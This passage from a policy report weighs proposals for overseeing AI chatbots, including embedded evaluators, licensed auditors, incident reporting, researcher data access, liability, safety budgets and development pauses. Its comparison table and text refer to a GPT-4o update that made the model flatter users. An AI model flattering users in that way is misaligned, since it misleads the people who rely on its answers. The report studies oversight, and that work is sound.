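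In a September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies, where they could verify safety practices, report incidents and watch new systems develop. According to Observer, Anthropic has begun to do this. These evaluators could see updates that an annual auditor would miss, and would know which version the company had tested. They could also hear from staff who were uneasy about a model. However, evaluators who work beside the same people every day may become reluctant to criticise them.

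Anthropic can also withdraw the access it gives outsiders. Belli describes how social media companies withdrew access that they had voluntarily given researchers. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political ads on its platform. In 2023, Twitter began charging academics up to tens of thousands of dollars a month for data that had been free.

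Many groups therefore want the law to require checks. On 16 September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media asked the US Senate for mandatory independent audits and government-set safety standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had asked for mandatory national rules, including testing standards and independent assessments, according to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). The coalition also wants states to remain free to add stricter rules.

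#### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

An auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR is one of the few testers that OpenAI lists as having no financial ties to it, so refusing payment evidently doesn't remove the pressure, because the company still controls access.

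California's experts recommend that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. If the state assigned auditors, one who displeased a developer could still get work. Companies would continue to pay, but they couldn't reward a favourable report by rehiring the auditor. The state could also revoke the licence of an auditor who lacked independence or technical skill.

#### Are there enough auditors?

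Most of the people who can evaluate the leading models work for the companies that build them, and nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to Hatheway. The shortage of outside evaluators could make audits slow or superficial, but how severe it is depends on how often the law requires audits.

If nine developers each released six major models or upgrades a year, and auditing each release took four evaluators six weeks, the audits would require 1,296 weeks of work, or about 28 people working 46 weeks a year. Giving every weekly update the same audit would take about 244 people, equal to 40 percent of the 604 technical safety researchers that one survey counted worldwide in 2025. The real work could take much longer, but auditing major releases looks feasible, while auditing every update would take many people away from research.

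Ball prefers private verification to government licensing. The two can be combined, with private experts doing the testing and a public body setting the standard. If companies could choose both the auditor and the standard, the audit would add little to what they already publish.

### Checks after release

#### Reporting incidents and near misses

The Commons committee wants companies to report incidents and near misses, and California's experts want to cut the usual deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Faster reports would help a regulator warn other companies about a shared fault, but a shorter deadline would not help companies detect incidents sooner. OpenAI discovered the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account only after the shooting, so it could not have reported that account during the months when a warning might have helped.

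Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries collect reports of near misses as part of their safety systems, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. It isn't obvious what should count as a near miss for a chatbot. If every conversation with signs of suicidal planning counted, OpenAI might have to file reports on 1.8 million people a week, and those reports would expose many people's private suffering. Companies would do better to report how often common problems occur, and to file individual reports only for deaths, serious injuries and new kinds of failure.

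California's experts also want the state to be able to order an immediate shutdown if a company refuses to act in an emergency. This power could matter if a model were attacking other computers. For most chatbot faults, a regulator would need a smaller power, such as ordering a company to restore an earlier version.

#### Letting researchers see how people use chatbots

With access to a company's usage data, researchers could look for harms the company had overlooked. The EU already gives researchers a legal right to use private data to study risks on large social media platforms, and Belli, who worked on that process, wants chatbot regulators to learn from it. Access would mainly help researchers find more risks, though it could also help them find risks sooner.

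Privacy is the strongest objection. Belli himself points out that people tell chatbots their secrets directly, while social media companies have to infer them from behaviour. Removing names doesn't solve this, because people may still be recognisable from the stories they tell. A safer approach would keep the conversations on the company's computers. Researchers would submit questions and receive only totals, much as Anthropic's analysts do with Clio. An auditor would need to confirm that the company had run the analysis correctly.

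Senators Brian Schatz, Katie Britt and several colleagues have asked for less intrusive steps. They wrote to eight companies requesting consistent safety disclosures when the companies release models and long-term research into users' emotional wellbeing (Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Schatz, Britt, Colleagues Press AI Companies*). The companies would still choose which questions to ask, so they could avoid inconvenient ones.

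#### Protecting people who test in good faith

Abraham and Bucknall also want a legal safe harbour for testers, because most developers' terms may discourage independent tests. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the developer within a set time. These conditions would make it harder for a rival or a criminal to pose as a researcher.

The ban on commercial purposes may be too strict. For example, Cisco might not qualify for protection because it sells security products, even though its test results are useful to the public. A regulator could also protect commercial testers who meet the other conditions and do not use the results to build a competing model.

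### Duty of care and liability

A duty of care would require companies to take reasonable precautions against harm they can foresee. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls on Congress to create such a duty toward children who use chatbots, including safety evaluations and published results. The duty could affect all four measures of pace, because a company that ignored user complaints or rushed its tests would have trouble defending itself in court.

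The article's example is ChatGPT for Teens, which Common Sense Media rated an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026 because it didn't reliably refer teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional. The article suggests that a legal duty would probably have led OpenAI to catch the problem before release. OpenAI already tests how its models respond to talk of suicide, so a requirement to test might not have been enough. A requirement to fix the problems it found would have done more.

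Congress is also considering narrower rules. In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions that simulate relationships with minors and require companies to verify users' ages. *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026) also describes a rival bill built around parental controls.

#### Proving that the chatbot caused the harm

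Liability works as a check only if injured people can win their lawsuits. Florida has sued OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University, alleging that the gunman sought ChatGPT's advice. Even if the state can show what ChatGPT told him, OpenAI can argue that he would have carried out the attack anyway. Families who sue after a suicide face the same difficulty. Character.AI settled with the family of the 14-year-old from Florida, and settlements leave the legal question open for the next family.

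Companies also have less incentive to delay a launch when harm is hard to prove. In the earlier example of two companies in a race, each early launch did $100 million of harm to users, and a company would wait only if it expected to pay more than $35 million of that. If victims could prove causation for only a tenth of the harm, the company would expect to pay $10 million and would launch early. A regulator could restore the incentive by fining companies that skip reasonable tests, whether or not anyone can prove an injury.

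A company may also run out of money. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Disney opened the bidding for a licence to its technology at $20 million. A company with $20 million left can't pay a $40 million judgment, so the threat of a larger judgment won't make it more careful. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would have its own reason to demand tests. But insurers would struggle to set a fair price while nobody knows how often chatbots cause harm.

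### A minimum safety budget

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and other researchers urged companies to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $7 billion in 2025 on research computing, staff and other costs. If all of that counted as research and development, a third of it would be about $2.3 billion, roughly two to six times the earlier estimates of Anthropic's safety spending.

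Reserving a fixed share of a company's research budget for safety would keep safety's portion from shrinking as the budget grew, but companies would have a strong incentive to relabel other work as safety. For example, making a model follow instructions better improves both safety and sales. OpenAI might also want to count its $1 billion in cyberdefence credits. A regulator would need an accounting standard and auditors to enforce it, and even then a company could spend the whole amount on one risk.

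A fixed share of the research budget is also a poor measure for some safety work. The cost of reviewing dangerous conversations depends on the number of users rather than on research spending. A companion app built on another developer's model might have millions of users and almost no research budget, so a third of that budget would pay for very little. Requiring companies to publish how many staff and how much computing power they devote to safety would be easier, and it would show whether a minimum was needed.

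### Slowing development

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months while they agreed on shared safety rules, but the developers did not stop. *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, revived the idea of slowing down until such rules exist.

Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill in September 2026 that would halt advanced AI development until a federal regulator had established safety rules, and would ban "superintelligent AI" (Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). California's experts propose a narrower measure, which would limit the use of AI to design more capable AI.

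Opponents say that a country that slows down alone will lose its lead. China has voiced concern that American calls for a slowdown are meant to keep it from catching up, according to Observer. An agreement that both countries could verify would answer much of the opponents' objection but would take a long time to negotiate. A national pause could still be worthwhile if the danger were great enough, even though some developers abroad would continue.

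A pause would give safety researchers more time before the next model, but it would help people who use today's chatbots only if companies reassigned staff to improve those chatbots.

### Two cases compared

The table gives a judgement of how each proposal would probably have affected the GPT-4o flattery update and OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's accounts.

| Proposal | Measure it mainly addresses | Flattery update | Tumbler Ridge accounts |
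|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Testing time, coverage | Yes, if it covered updates and included a test for flattery | No, unless approval also covered monitoring |
| Independent auditors | Coverage | Possibly, if they had acted on the testers' unease | Possibly, by testing whether banned users could return |
| Three triggers | Coverage | Would probably have recorded the change without stopping it | No |
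| Incident reporting | Speed of response | Only after release | No, unless a ban for violent content counted as a near miss |
| Researchers' access to data | Coverage, speed of detection | Only after release, and probably later than users | Unlikely, because researchers would see only totals |
| Protection for testers | Coverage | Only after release | No |
| Duty of care and liability | All four, indirectly | Weak incentive, since few users could prove an injury | Stronger incentive, but causation is hard to prove |
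| Minimum safety budget | Resources | Only if OpenAI had spent the money on a test for flattery | Only if OpenAI had spent it on detecting banned users |
| Slower development | Testing time | No, because it was an update to an existing model | No |

Most of the proposals focus on the model, so they are better suited to problems like the flattery update than to the Tumbler Ridge case. The decision not to call the police and OpenAI's failure to catch the second account were the main failures in that case, and both involved the people and software around the model.

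An auditor could easily check for the second failure. Testers could open accounts, break the rules until the company banned them, then return and measure how long the company took to notice. The decision whether to refer a banned user to the police is harder to audit, but an auditor could review a sample of bans and ask independent experts which users they would have referred. Neither check would require new research or delay any model's release.

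### The case against new rules

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) warns that many AI risks are still poorly understood, so early rules could be badly designed and obstruct better ones. He suggests that companies try imperfect safety practices and keep revising them, as they do with their products. Critics could then judge a company by how often it revises its framework and whether it resolves the open questions it lists.

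This argument is strong, because a law passed in 2023 might have required single-question tests and left out agents. But companies can also revise a safety policy to make it weaker, and several have weakened their promises to pause since Karnofsky wrote. A law could instead require testing and let a regulator update the tests every year.

Rules also tend to favour large companies, because an audit costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. A $5 million audit would equal about 0.05 percent of Anthropic's spending in 2025, but 1.6 percent of MiniMax's spending over nine months. Critics of SB 1047 feared that it would stifle innovation and crush developers who share their models freely. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, but a small company can run a dangerous companion app. An exemption based on the number of users and the type of product would protect new firms while still covering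 the apps that most need checking.

Waiting for a regulator's approval can also hurt users. If a regulator had taken an extra month to approve OpenAI's October 2025 update, which improved ChatGPT's answers to people in distress, people in crisis would have spent that month with the worse version. A regulator gets blamed when it approves something harmful but rarely when it delays something useful, so it may become too cautious. A fixed deadline for each decision would limit that risk.

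The Commons committee replies that safeguards will help the economy, because people won't adopt AI they don't trust. It calculates from OECD estimates that AI could make Britain's economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but this figure doesn't show how much of the gain depends on safety rules. Belli observes that the food, car and pharmaceutical industries have prospered under much heavier regulation. Their success shows that strict rules needn't destroy an industry, but not that any particular rule is worth its cost.

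Ball worries most that a body with the power to keep chatbots off the market could come under pressure from AI companies or their opponents, and that a government could use it to punish a company whose chatbot gave answers the government disliked. China's review before release already covers political content. A democratic country could reduce this danger by listing in law the harms the regulator may consider, requiring it to publish its reasons, and letting companies appeal to a court.
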